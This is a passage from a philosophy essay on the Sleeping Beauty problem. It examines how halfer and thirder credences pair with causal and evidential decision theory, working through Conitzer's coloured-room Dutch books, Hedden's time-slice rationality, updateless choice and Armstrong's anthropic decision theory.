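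If her choice is linked to both results, she counts two bets either way and needs a credence of 1/2, which she could get by adopting the Thirder Rule in this case. Changing rules would not help her against Conitzer's Dutch book for followers of EDT, because halfers and thirders agree about all the credences involved.

### White, black and grey

Beauty again wakes on both days, and only the colour of the room distinguishes her awakenings. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

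| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last world. In each of the other three, exactly one of her two awakenings is in a white room, so the Halfer Rule, the Thirder Rule and the random-draw rule all assign each of those worlds a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the second coin landed on grey is 1/3, and it is the same if she wakes in a black room.

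Conitzer's bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another whenever Beauty is in a white or black room. He only needs to know the room's colour, which she can also see.

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −$24 | +$9 |
| Number of such rooms | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1, so everyone accepts it. In the white room, a follower of CDT values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, or −$2, and refuses. A follower of EDT reasons that the colours are symmetric, so if she accepts here she also accepts in the black room. For her the bet is worth

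2/3 × 2 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = $4.

She accepts, does the same in any black room, and is certain to lose $2. On Sunday, her expected loss from always taking the second bet is $3.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of black rooms. Beauty counts what she would win by betting in them, but only in worlds consistent with her seeing a white room. The one excluded world, black followed by grey, is the only one where a bet in a black room loses. From the standpoint of a thirder who follows CDT, a halfer who follows EDT makes two mistakes. She gives too little credence to worlds with several awakenings like her present one, and she counts her act too many times in those worlds. These errors cancel in ordinary Sleeping Beauty, but in the white room she makes only the second.

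The next table gives the credence that each kind of agent needs in order to bet at the odds that are fair on Sunday.

| | CDT | EDT, linked only to awakenings with the same evidence | EDT, linked to all awakenings with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty: heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Technicolor Beauty: heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two coins: a match | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| White or black room: grey | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

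The CDT column always matches the Thirder Rule, and the middle column always matches the Halfer Rule. The last column is the probability on Sunday. An EDT follower whose choices are linked across colours is safe in these cases if she bets as though she had never seen the colour. Christiano recommends the same for the calculator.

A defender of tracking could therefore give up both rules and derive the credence directly from the bets. At p = 0.5, Beauty would then need a credence of 3/7 in grey on seeing a white room. But this differs from the right answer, which nobody had doubted and which follows from ruling out one of four equally likely worlds. Conitzer considers a halfer who reaches 1/2 by including white and black rooms in her reference class but not grey ones, and objects that only the details of the bets could justify this choice.

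The original pairing still has supporters. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty. This defence works when the awakenings are exactly alike, but if Beauty sees coloured paper and expects to make the same choice whatever its colour, switching to EDT does not protect her.

### Whether the other room has to count

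Unlike Briggs's proof, the Dutch book depends on the premise that an act can be evidence about choices made with different but symmetric information. If Beauty's decision in the white room gave her no evidence about her decision in the black room, her expected winnings there would be the same whether she accepted or refused, and would cancel out of the comparison. A follower of EDT would then bet at thirder odds, as Briggs intended.

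Conitzer thinks it unreasonable to deny the premise. Someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly should also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless there is a reason to think the side matters. Beauty's story could include such a reason, for example a neurological examination showing that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. But the examination could equally have shown that colour has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one version of the story.

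The link need not be perfect. Let r be the amount by which accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black one. The bet is worth 2/3 × 9 × (1 + r) − 8, or 6r − 2, so she takes it if r is above 1/3. With other stakes, any positive r would be enough to trap her.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, defines a follower of EDT roughly as someone who asks whether to change how she chooses at all the awakenings she cannot tell apart from this one, and assumes that her choices everywhere else stay the same. On this definition she ignores the link as a matter of principle. The definition is sensible for studying which plans are stable, but it is hard to justify as a claim about evidence. EDT weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, and her act bears on what she does in the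 black room. If she takes one box because her choice is linked to a demon's prediction, she can hardly dismiss a link to her own reasoning in a room of another colour.

She might reply that she already knows how she reasons, so her act gives her no further evidence about the black room. But that knowledge would also threaten the link between Monday and Tuesday in the original experiment, and a halfer needs that link to escape Hitchcock's bets.

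The problem also arises for people with intact memories. Conitzer replaces the two colours with two women, White and Black, who are psychological twins with a joint account. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and otherwise both wake in separate rooms. The payoffs and the calculation are as before, and the account loses $2. Conitzer admits that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when two people incur it together, since rational people can do badly as a group in the prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, White and Black share a goal, which is to increase the account. A follower of EDT could limit the theory to cases where her act is evidence about a demon or a brain lesion, which the Dutch book does not affect, but Conitzer doubts that the theory can be restricted coherently.

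### When the best plan survives waking

A follower of CDT fares better with coloured rooms. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that if she uses the Thirder Rule, her choices are ex ante optimal in every "additive" game. In such a game, her acts affect neither her later awakenings nor the information she has in them, and each act adds its own amount to the total payoff, whatever she does at other awakenings. The result holds however different the awakenings look. Among awakenings she cannot tell apart, the Thirder Rule gives each a credence proportional to the probability that its world had on Sunday, which is also the awakening's weight in the total payoff expected on Sunday. She cannot be Dutch-booked with such bets, because refusing them all would have been a better plan.

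The guarantee fails when the value of one act depends on the others. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her winnings from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises them from nothing to $100. If she follows CDT, she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have got $200 by always pressing Left. The game involves no coin toss, and her credences are not in dispute.

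Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the same game. On tails, she also wakes three times but gets $100 for each press of Left. Both rules put her credence in heads at 0.99, and with that credence a follower of CDT presses Right. Judged on Sunday, that plan has an expected value of $99, while always pressing Left has an expected value of $201. CDT would lead her to press Left only if her credence in heads were below 1/2, so a belief chosen for its results would be plainly wrong about the coin.

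Beauty can do better if she can randomise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, report a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. If all the links between choices run through exact copies of the agent, a thirder who follows CDT can always keep to the ex ante optimal plan. In the original Three Awakenings, the best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. If Beauty expects to follow this plan at her other awakenings, Left and Right look equally good to her now, so she has no reason to depart from it.

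However, she may have no reason to depart from a bad plan either. This is true of always pressing Right, which is worth $100, and of pressing Right with a probability of about 0.85, which is worth $79 and is the worst plan available. This happens because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) show, a thirder who follows CDT has no reason to depart from a plan exactly when no small shift in the probabilities of her acts would raise its value on Sunday to first order. The best plan meets this condition, but so do lesser local maxima and any minimum where the slope is zero.

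A halfer who follows EDT in Tewolde and colleagues' sense reconsiders all her matching awakenings together, so she avoids these traps when there is only one kind of awakening. With two colours, she can still settle on the worse option. Suppose she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one, and gets $10 for pressing Left in both, $5 for pressing Right in both and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press Right in the black room and holds that fixed, she will press Right in the white one too, because pressing Left there would get her nothing.

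Cooper and colleagues also ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs could reconcile CDT with the best plan when the links do not run through exact copies. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might be 50% confident that she is a simulation the demon is running to predict her. If she is, taking one box causes the demon to put the million in the real agent's box, so CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500. The method extends to many other cases, but it can require strange beliefs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea has to be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation inside her sister's reasoning. The method also requires the other party's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's plan. For some problems where that behaviour changes discontinuously, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best plan in every case.

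Matching credence to decision theory therefore protects an agent less than Briggs's proof suggests. Thirding protects a follower of CDT against separate bets, whatever colour the rooms are. But halfing protects a follower of EDT only while her choices are linked to exactly those awakenings she cannot tell apart, and a piece of coloured paper can make that condition fail.

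## Whether the objection is a reductio, and of what

A reductio ad absurdum starts from a set of claims and derives a conclusion that nobody can accept. It shows that at least one of the claims is false, but finding out which one requires other evidence.

DiGiovanni's complaint about tracking leaves the same question open. The trouble comes from four claims:

- CDT and EDT both deserve some confidence.
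- A person's credences must, together with her decision theory, protect her from a sure loss that she could have foreseen.
- Her credence about a coin should not vary with her view of rational choice.
- She acts on the credences she has at the time, and not on a plan fixed earlier.

Suppose Beauty averages the theories and gives EDT a weight of 0.5. If she bets according to her credence when she wakes, only a credence of 0.43 in heads protects her from a sure loss. She then reads an argument that raises the weight to 0.75, and now she needs a credence of 0.47. She has learned nothing about the coin, so by the third claim she should leave her credence alone. But any credence she keeps throughout will expose her to a sure loss at one weight or the other.

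If Beauty is permitted to accept a foreseeable loss, she can keep her credence. If she settles all her bets on Sunday, her credence on waking has no effect on them. She could also be certain of one decision theory, and so never have a reason to change her credence. Or she could agree with Briggs that what she believes may depend on her view about how to choose.

A further assumption, which is easier to miss, is that Beauty uses the same credence under both theories. If she instead used each theory's own credence, she would be safe at any weight, but she would still have to say what she thinks about the coin.

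### Accepting a foreseeable loss

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the second claim. DiGiovanni considers two versions of the experiment with Briggs's bets, which cost a thirder who follows EDT about $5 however the coin lands. In one version, Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. She has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she takes the first and commits to refusing the second. In the other version, she makes no commitment. When she wakes, she thinks tails twice as likely as heads, and the second bet looks slightly favourable. DiGiovanni thinks she should take it, and that the combined loss does not make this decision a mistake.

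One could object that a woman who commits to betting as if she had never updated does not really hold the updated belief. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only the acts available to her, and that her commitment has removed one of her options. This seems right, since a man who hands over his car keys before a party may still believe at midnight that he is fit to drive.

Brian Hedden defends a more general version of this view. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) describes a young leftist who expects to be a conservative at 60. In his youth he would rather give money to left-wing causes, whatever he does later, and at 60 he will want to give to right-wing causes, whatever he did before. Yet at both ages he would prefer making neither donation to making both.

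Many philosophers infer from a foreseeable loss that something is wrong with the attitudes that lead to it. On Hedden's reconstruction, they reason that the man ought to make each donation when the time comes but ought not to make both, so he is bound to do something he ought not to do. They conclude that attitudes that make this unavoidable must be irrational. Hedden objects that "he ought not to make both" is not a requirement on anyone, because a person's only options at a given moment are the decisions he can make at that moment. The young man can decide not to donate at 60, but this gains him nothing if he doesn't expect his older self to carry out the decision.

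Hedden compares the man's younger and older selves with the two prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner confesses for good reasons and both serve longer than they had to, but it does not follow that either was irrational. A foreseeable loss is at most a symptom of irrationality, and rational people can suffer one too. For example, someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple will pay ten cents for each of three swaps and end up with what she started with. Hedden suggests that her preferences are irrational for a separate reason, which is that her reasons for preferring one pie to another cannot form a cycle. In another example, Satan offers a woman infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another, and sends her to Hell only if she eats infinitely many of them. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them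 all. She goes to Hell as a result, but Hedden finds nothing wrong with her preferences.

If he is right, Beauty's $5 loss is a reason to re-examine her credence of 1/3, but only her evidence can show whether the credence is wrong. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni applies Hedden's idea to cases like hers. Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on waking have the same values but different evidence, so he treats them as two decision-makers who may need to coordinate. The later one decides only what to do now, and has no duty to make sure that a sequence the earlier one began turns out well.

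This has a drawback, which is easier to see with larger stakes. Suppose the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Sunday, Beauty expects to lose $3 on average if she takes it whenever she wakes, so she would pay up to $3 to have the researchers keep the bookmaker out. But at each awakening, as a thirder who follows EDT, she would pay up to $1.60 to have them let him back in. Two people with different evidence can work against each other like this without either being irrational, but it is harder to accept in one person whose aims have not changed and who knew on Sunday exactly what evidence she would have.

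The view affects more than Dutch books. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden holds that a person's earlier and later selves are rationally related much as two different people are. He recognises that this conflicts with conditionalization, which requires a person's new credences to fit her old ones. DiGiovanni relies on conditionalization in his argument for anthropic updating, but he could probably restate that argument as a claim about what a person's present evidence supports, without mentioning what she used to think.

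### Reasons for belief that are not about bets

Pragmatists will ask what justifies a way of forming beliefs if good bets do not. DiGiovanni answers that beliefs may be "a primitive" for an agent, justified by basic epistemic principles. He asks pragmatists to imagine a life consisting of a single decision, with no series of bets to lose. Few of them would say that a person living it could believe whatever she liked. He also finds Christiano inconsistent for letting principles such as simplicity guide the choice of a prior but not updating.

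DiGiovanni's own case for anthropic updating does not mention choice. Suppose a world contains n observers, counting each moment of experience separately, and k of them have Beauty's present evidence. The probability that she would have this evidence if that world were actual is

the probability that she would exist there × k/n.

This assumes that, if she existed there, she was equally likely to be any of the n observers. If any world suited to her existence was bound to contain her, the first factor is 1 and the result is k/n, as in SSA with a large reference class. If she was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor is proportional to n, so the n cancels, leaving k, as in the Thirder Rule. The Halfer Rule instead requires that she was never going to be anyone other than the observer she is.

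A commenter complained that DiGiovanni simply assumes the view of "I" that leads to updating. The complaint is partly fair, since he offers the view only as a plausible alternative and admits some sympathy for the Halfer Rule. But his opponents have to argue about identity and existence, so someone who cannot decide between the two sides is uncertain about those topics, not about Newcomb's problem.

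Hedden's work gives further support to the idea that some epistemic principles do not depend on bets. Consider again the woman whose credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6. She paid $5.90 for each of two $10 tickets because she valued each at $6. Hedden would have her value a purchase by going through the outcomes with the price included. At a price of x dollars, the rain ticket is then worth

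0.6 × (10 − x) + 0.6 × (−x) = 6 − 1.2x.

She will therefore pay no more than $5 for either ticket. If she buys both at $5 each, she gets back exactly what she spent. Her credences still add up to 1.2, but these bets no longer expose the fault. Hedden concludes that if such credences are possible, people must accept some requirements on credence because those requirements are plausible in themselves.

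In the passage DiGiovanni quotes about adjusting beliefs to suit bets, Carlsmith adds that the best policy beforehand often conflicts with the best act afterwards outside anthropics too, and that believing whatever leads to the right act is not an attractive solution. For example, someone who regrets promising to help a friend move house can still carry the boxes without first persuading himself that he enjoys it.

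*How to not do decision theory backwards* turns this complaint into a general method. DiGiovanni argues that the verdict "I should refuse this bet" is just a claim that one has decisive reasons to refuse it. Feeling sure of the verdict does not add another reason, though it may help one find the reasons. For example, he feels strongly that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself in a prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that his choice is evidence of what his copy will do. Another is functional decision theory's view that a decision-maker is an algorithm, which here runs in both bodies. He thinks one should judge each idea on its merits, and suspects that many people accept the second because it yields cooperation.

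One might reply that a strong intuition can reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni thinks such intuitions are weak evidence in decision theory, because people get very little feedback on whether they are right. Unlike a chess player, who finds out whether her hunches win games, someone with a hunch about Sleeping Beauty never finds out whether it was correct.

DiGiovanni's standard also applies to his own charge that tracking is bizarre. That charge rests on an intuition about a conclusion, and the essay extends its method to epistemology, so the intuition cannot count directly against tracking. He needs a reason, and the one he gives is that updating concerns what the world is like, while decision theory concerns how to act. His objection therefore depends on whether the two are as separate as he thinks.

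### Choosing a plan beforehand

Carlsmith's advice to bet differently without believing differently also needs a theory to support it. A halfer who follows CDT calculates that Hitchcock's waking bet is worth taking. If she refuses it anyway, she is not acting on her present credences as CDT recommends, so she gives up the fourth claim.

Updateless decision theories give it up by design. An updateless follower of EDT chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to her prior and then follows it. Judged on Sunday, always taking Hitchcock's waking bet loses money on average, so she refuses it whatever her credence on waking. A follower of CDT who could bind herself on Sunday would choose the same policy, because doing so would cause her to refuse on both days. Uncertainty between the two theories would therefore not affect her bets, and she could be a halfer or a thirder for reasons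 unrelated to choice. Christiano's remedy for the calculator is also updateless.

The case for updateless choice is clearest in Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at judging character will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay when they arrive. Carlsmith observes that the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay, and wonders why he should not skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother is in the city when they arrive, and the driver, who is harmless, demands that she burn $5. The mother values her son's life as much as he does, but he is already safe, and burning the money would achieve nothing. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city is in the same position.

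Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for updateless theories. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it expects that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor tells you so and asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays, although she knows she will get nothing for it. DiGiovanni would commit to paying if he had the chance before the toss, but without a prior commitment he would refuse, on the grounds that the world where the coin landed heads does not exist. Beauty's situation is less extreme because she has not ruled out either result when she wakes, so she can follow her Sunday plan without giving weight to a world she knows is not actual.

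DiGiovanni also doubts that people can bind themselves just by forming an intention. In his view, deciding on Sunday to refuse a bet does not oblige a person to refuse it later, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to obey it. This limits his answer to Briggs's bets, since Beauty can avoid the loss by committing herself, but only if something will hold her to it, such as an instruction to the researchers to turn the bookmaker away.

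### Agents who can rewrite themselves

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argued that agents who could modify themselves would stop updating. Suppose an agent expects that her future self will update or become selfish, and so act against what she now wants. She does not want to fix particular acts in advance, because her future self will have more computing power to work out what to do. So she makes herself updateless and removes her selfish values. Nearly all later agents would descend from agents who had done this, or would be updateless from the start. The commenter thought it would be strange for updating to be correct when almost no agents did it.

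DiGiovanni agrees that such an agent should make herself updateless, but only from the prior she has when she does so. She can still update on everything she learned before then. Later agents would not update, because their predecessors had bound them not to, but DiGiovanni has no such predecessor.

The commenter then asked what should stop a person from going back further. Someone who becomes updateless in middle age might reflect that he would have done so at 15 if he had known about the idea, and decide to act on the prior he had then. DiGiovanni replied that not doing so would be a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical younger self, a point of view he no longer holds. Another reader asked why any present self should have the power to fix its outlook for ever, and whether one would have wanted to give that power to oneself at the age of ten.

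The challenge does not show that updating produces inaccurate beliefs, because an agent can have good reason to stop her future self from acting on a belief that will be justified. But it does raise a problem for anyone who gives up the fourth claim. An updateless agent needs a prior to plan from, and every candidate is her outlook at some particular moment. If she uses her present outlook, she has already updated on much of her evidence, and if she uses an earlier one, she may be acting on opinions she held as a child.

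### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong avoids asking what Beauty should believe on waking and looks only for the right decision. He starts from the fact that her acts reveal neither her credence nor her decision theory, because a halfer who follows EDT generally acts like a thirder who follows CDT. How much responsibility she takes for a joint decision makes a difference too. Consider his coupon again, which costs x pounds at each awakening and pays £1 on tails. The value of buying it is

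for a halfer who takes full responsibility for both purchases on tails, 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x),

for a thirder who takes responsibility for half of the pair, 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × (1 − x).

Both are positive when x is below 67p. One of Armstrong's strongest reasons for setting probability aside is that Dutch books do not distinguish between the two rules. The usual arguments for having probabilities show what people would lose without them, but no argument of that kind favours 1/3 over 1/2.

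His anthropic decision theory therefore uses only what all sides accept: the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, what Beauty values, and the fact that her choices match. On Sunday she works out the best policy, and he assumes that she can commit her later selves to it. He extends the same answer to copies who are created only when the experiment begins and so never had a Sunday. In support, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and is offered those memories back, for a price, for long enough to make her decision. He thinks she should not pay, because nothing in them would help her decide. DiGiovanni objects to extending the answer to these copies, because doing so appeals to the plans of someone who never existed.

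Armstrong applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's puzzle of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Before they can run an experiment to decide between them, a believer in SIA announces that the second is almost certainly true and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. If the philosopher is selfish, he should bet at even odds, because he can win only once. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he should accept the long odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet.

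This explains the bets without any strange belief about physics. But the philosopher may also want to know how large the universe is, and Armstrong's theory tells him only what to pay for bets. Tracking disappears on this approach because Beauty no longer has a credence on waking that could vary with her weight on EDT. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks there is a further question about how the coin landed. The theory is also incomplete when the agents differ from one another, because they then need to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong leaves this open.

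### Letting belief depend on choice

Briggs keeps the requirement to avoid sure losses, lets Beauty act on her present credences, and gives up the third claim. The best case for this starts from the fact that, in both CDT and EDT, an agent decides what to do by multiplying credences by values. If the purpose of a credence is to lead to good choices when combined with the rest of the calculation, we should expect the right credence to change when the rest changes, as it does between CDT and EDT. Briggs can add that the usual arguments for having numerical credences are already partly practical.

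Another chapter of Briggs's thesis distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt, and places violations of the Reflection Principle in the second group. One counterexample to the principle is a person who expects to lose her memory. Beauty expects this too, and if she is a thirder, she foresees on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall. So a critic could accept the distinction and argue that her losses show that her Sunday and waking selves cannot rely on each other, but not that either has the wrong credence.

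The greater difficulty is keeping the dependence from extending to other cases. Briggs's paper is about a coin in an artificial experiment, where many people have no firm opinion. But by the same reasoning, an agent with a slight doubt about CDT would almost ignore a good calculator, and a person in a red jacket would change her mind about a coin because she had come to care more about strangers. A defender can restrict the rule to impartial people or to exact copies, but needs a reason for the restriction beyond wanting to avoid these results.

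### Settling on one theory

The last way out is to be certain of one decision theory. A committed follower of CDT can answer 1/3, a committed follower of EDT can answer 1/2, and neither has to change their answer. The sure losses do not clearly favour either theory. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, followers of EDT lose money whether they are halfers or thirders, but Korzukhin has a Dutch book against people who follow CDT and use the Thirder Rule. It would also be odd to end a dispute of more than fifty years to keep a credence about a coin steady. DiGiovanni finds EDT the most appealing theory he knows, partly because it disregards outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible, but he is still not certain of it.

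Certainty about decision theory would hide the dependence more than remove it. A convinced follower of CDT could still say, "If I had accepted EDT, I would have needed a different opinion about the coin." Someone who thinks decision theory has nothing to do with coins should find that sentence as strange as they find tracking.

The commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* who compared double counting to mixing purple paint also wanted to give up anthropic updating, EDT or both. Someone with good arguments for adding the red paint first and good arguments for adding it second should not add it twice, but should reconsider why the order seemed to matter.

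DiGiovanni answered that if purple paint stands for the bets that look best beforehand, he is not trying to make purple. He then asked what makes betting odds correct, and the commenter replied that correct odds "systematically lead to winning". DiGiovanni's later essay, which draws on work with Jesse Clifton, rejects this kind of test because the theories disagree about what it means to do better under uncertainty. Nobody disputes that thirder odds earn Beauty the most money over many repetitions, only whether she should choose by that total when she has just woken and has made no commitment.

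The commenter also accused DiGiovanni of defending one flaw by pointing to another, since he had noted that some followers of EDT lose money even if they never update. A fault in one view does not excuse a fault in another, but that does not refute DiGiovanni's argument that pragmatists cannot use sure losses to prefer the Halfer Rule if it also leads to sure losses.

The commenter's own solution was that nobody should update on waking, whatever their decision theory. By itself, this does not remove the conflict. Suppose Beauty always keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, gives EDT a weight of 0.5 and averages the theories. A bookmaker can offer her these bets:

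| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$18.00 | +$18.50 |
| Bet at each awakening | +$17.00 | −$10.00 |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$1.00 | −$1.50 |

The Sunday bet is worth 25 cents. The waking bet is worth $3.50 under CDT and −$1.50 under EDT, which averages to $1, so she accepts both and loses. To be safe with a fixed credence of 1/2, she would also have to give up her confidence in CDT or follow a plan made on Sunday. Similarly, a fixed credence of 1/3 is safe only if she gives no weight to EDT.

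### What "ad hoc" has to mean

People usually call an assumption ad hoc when it has no independent support and someone adds it only to save a theory from a bad result. If DiGiovanni means this, the charge is too strong. Briggs derives the pairing of credences with decision theories from a general requirement, and once an agent has settled how to combine the theories, the formula fixes her credence exactly. Briggs's argument from accuracy also gives some separate support to the two pure answers, though for an undecided agent it gives a different answer from the argument from bets.

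The charge is more convincing if it means that the belief is held for the wrong kind of reason. Hedden mentions psychological research suggesting that people with an inflated sense of their own talents are happier and more successful. This may be a reason to want an inflated opinion of oneself, but it does not make an accurate opinion irrational. Similarly, Beauty's confidence in EDT may make it useful for her to have a credence of 1/2 in heads without making heads any more likely.

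DiGiovanni can then explain why his own remedy is not ad hoc. In a footnote to *How to not do decision theory backwards*, he says that an agent can avoid Dutch books by supplementing her beliefs, values and decision theory with commitments that they already recommend. Beauty's reason for committing herself on Sunday or for tracking is the same, that she wants more money, but committing changes what she will do, while tracking changes what she thinks about the coin.

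But in this form the charge is not an independent argument against Briggs, who denies that practical reasons are the wrong kind of reason for a credence. It should matter more to someone who is undecided about that. She may have accepted the requirement to avoid sure losses because it explained what was wrong with being 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain. She now finds that the same requirement would make her revise her credence about a coin whenever she changes her mind about Newcomb's problem. She can reasonably ask whether a weaker requirement would explain the first example, and Hedden's treatment of the two tickets suggests that it would.
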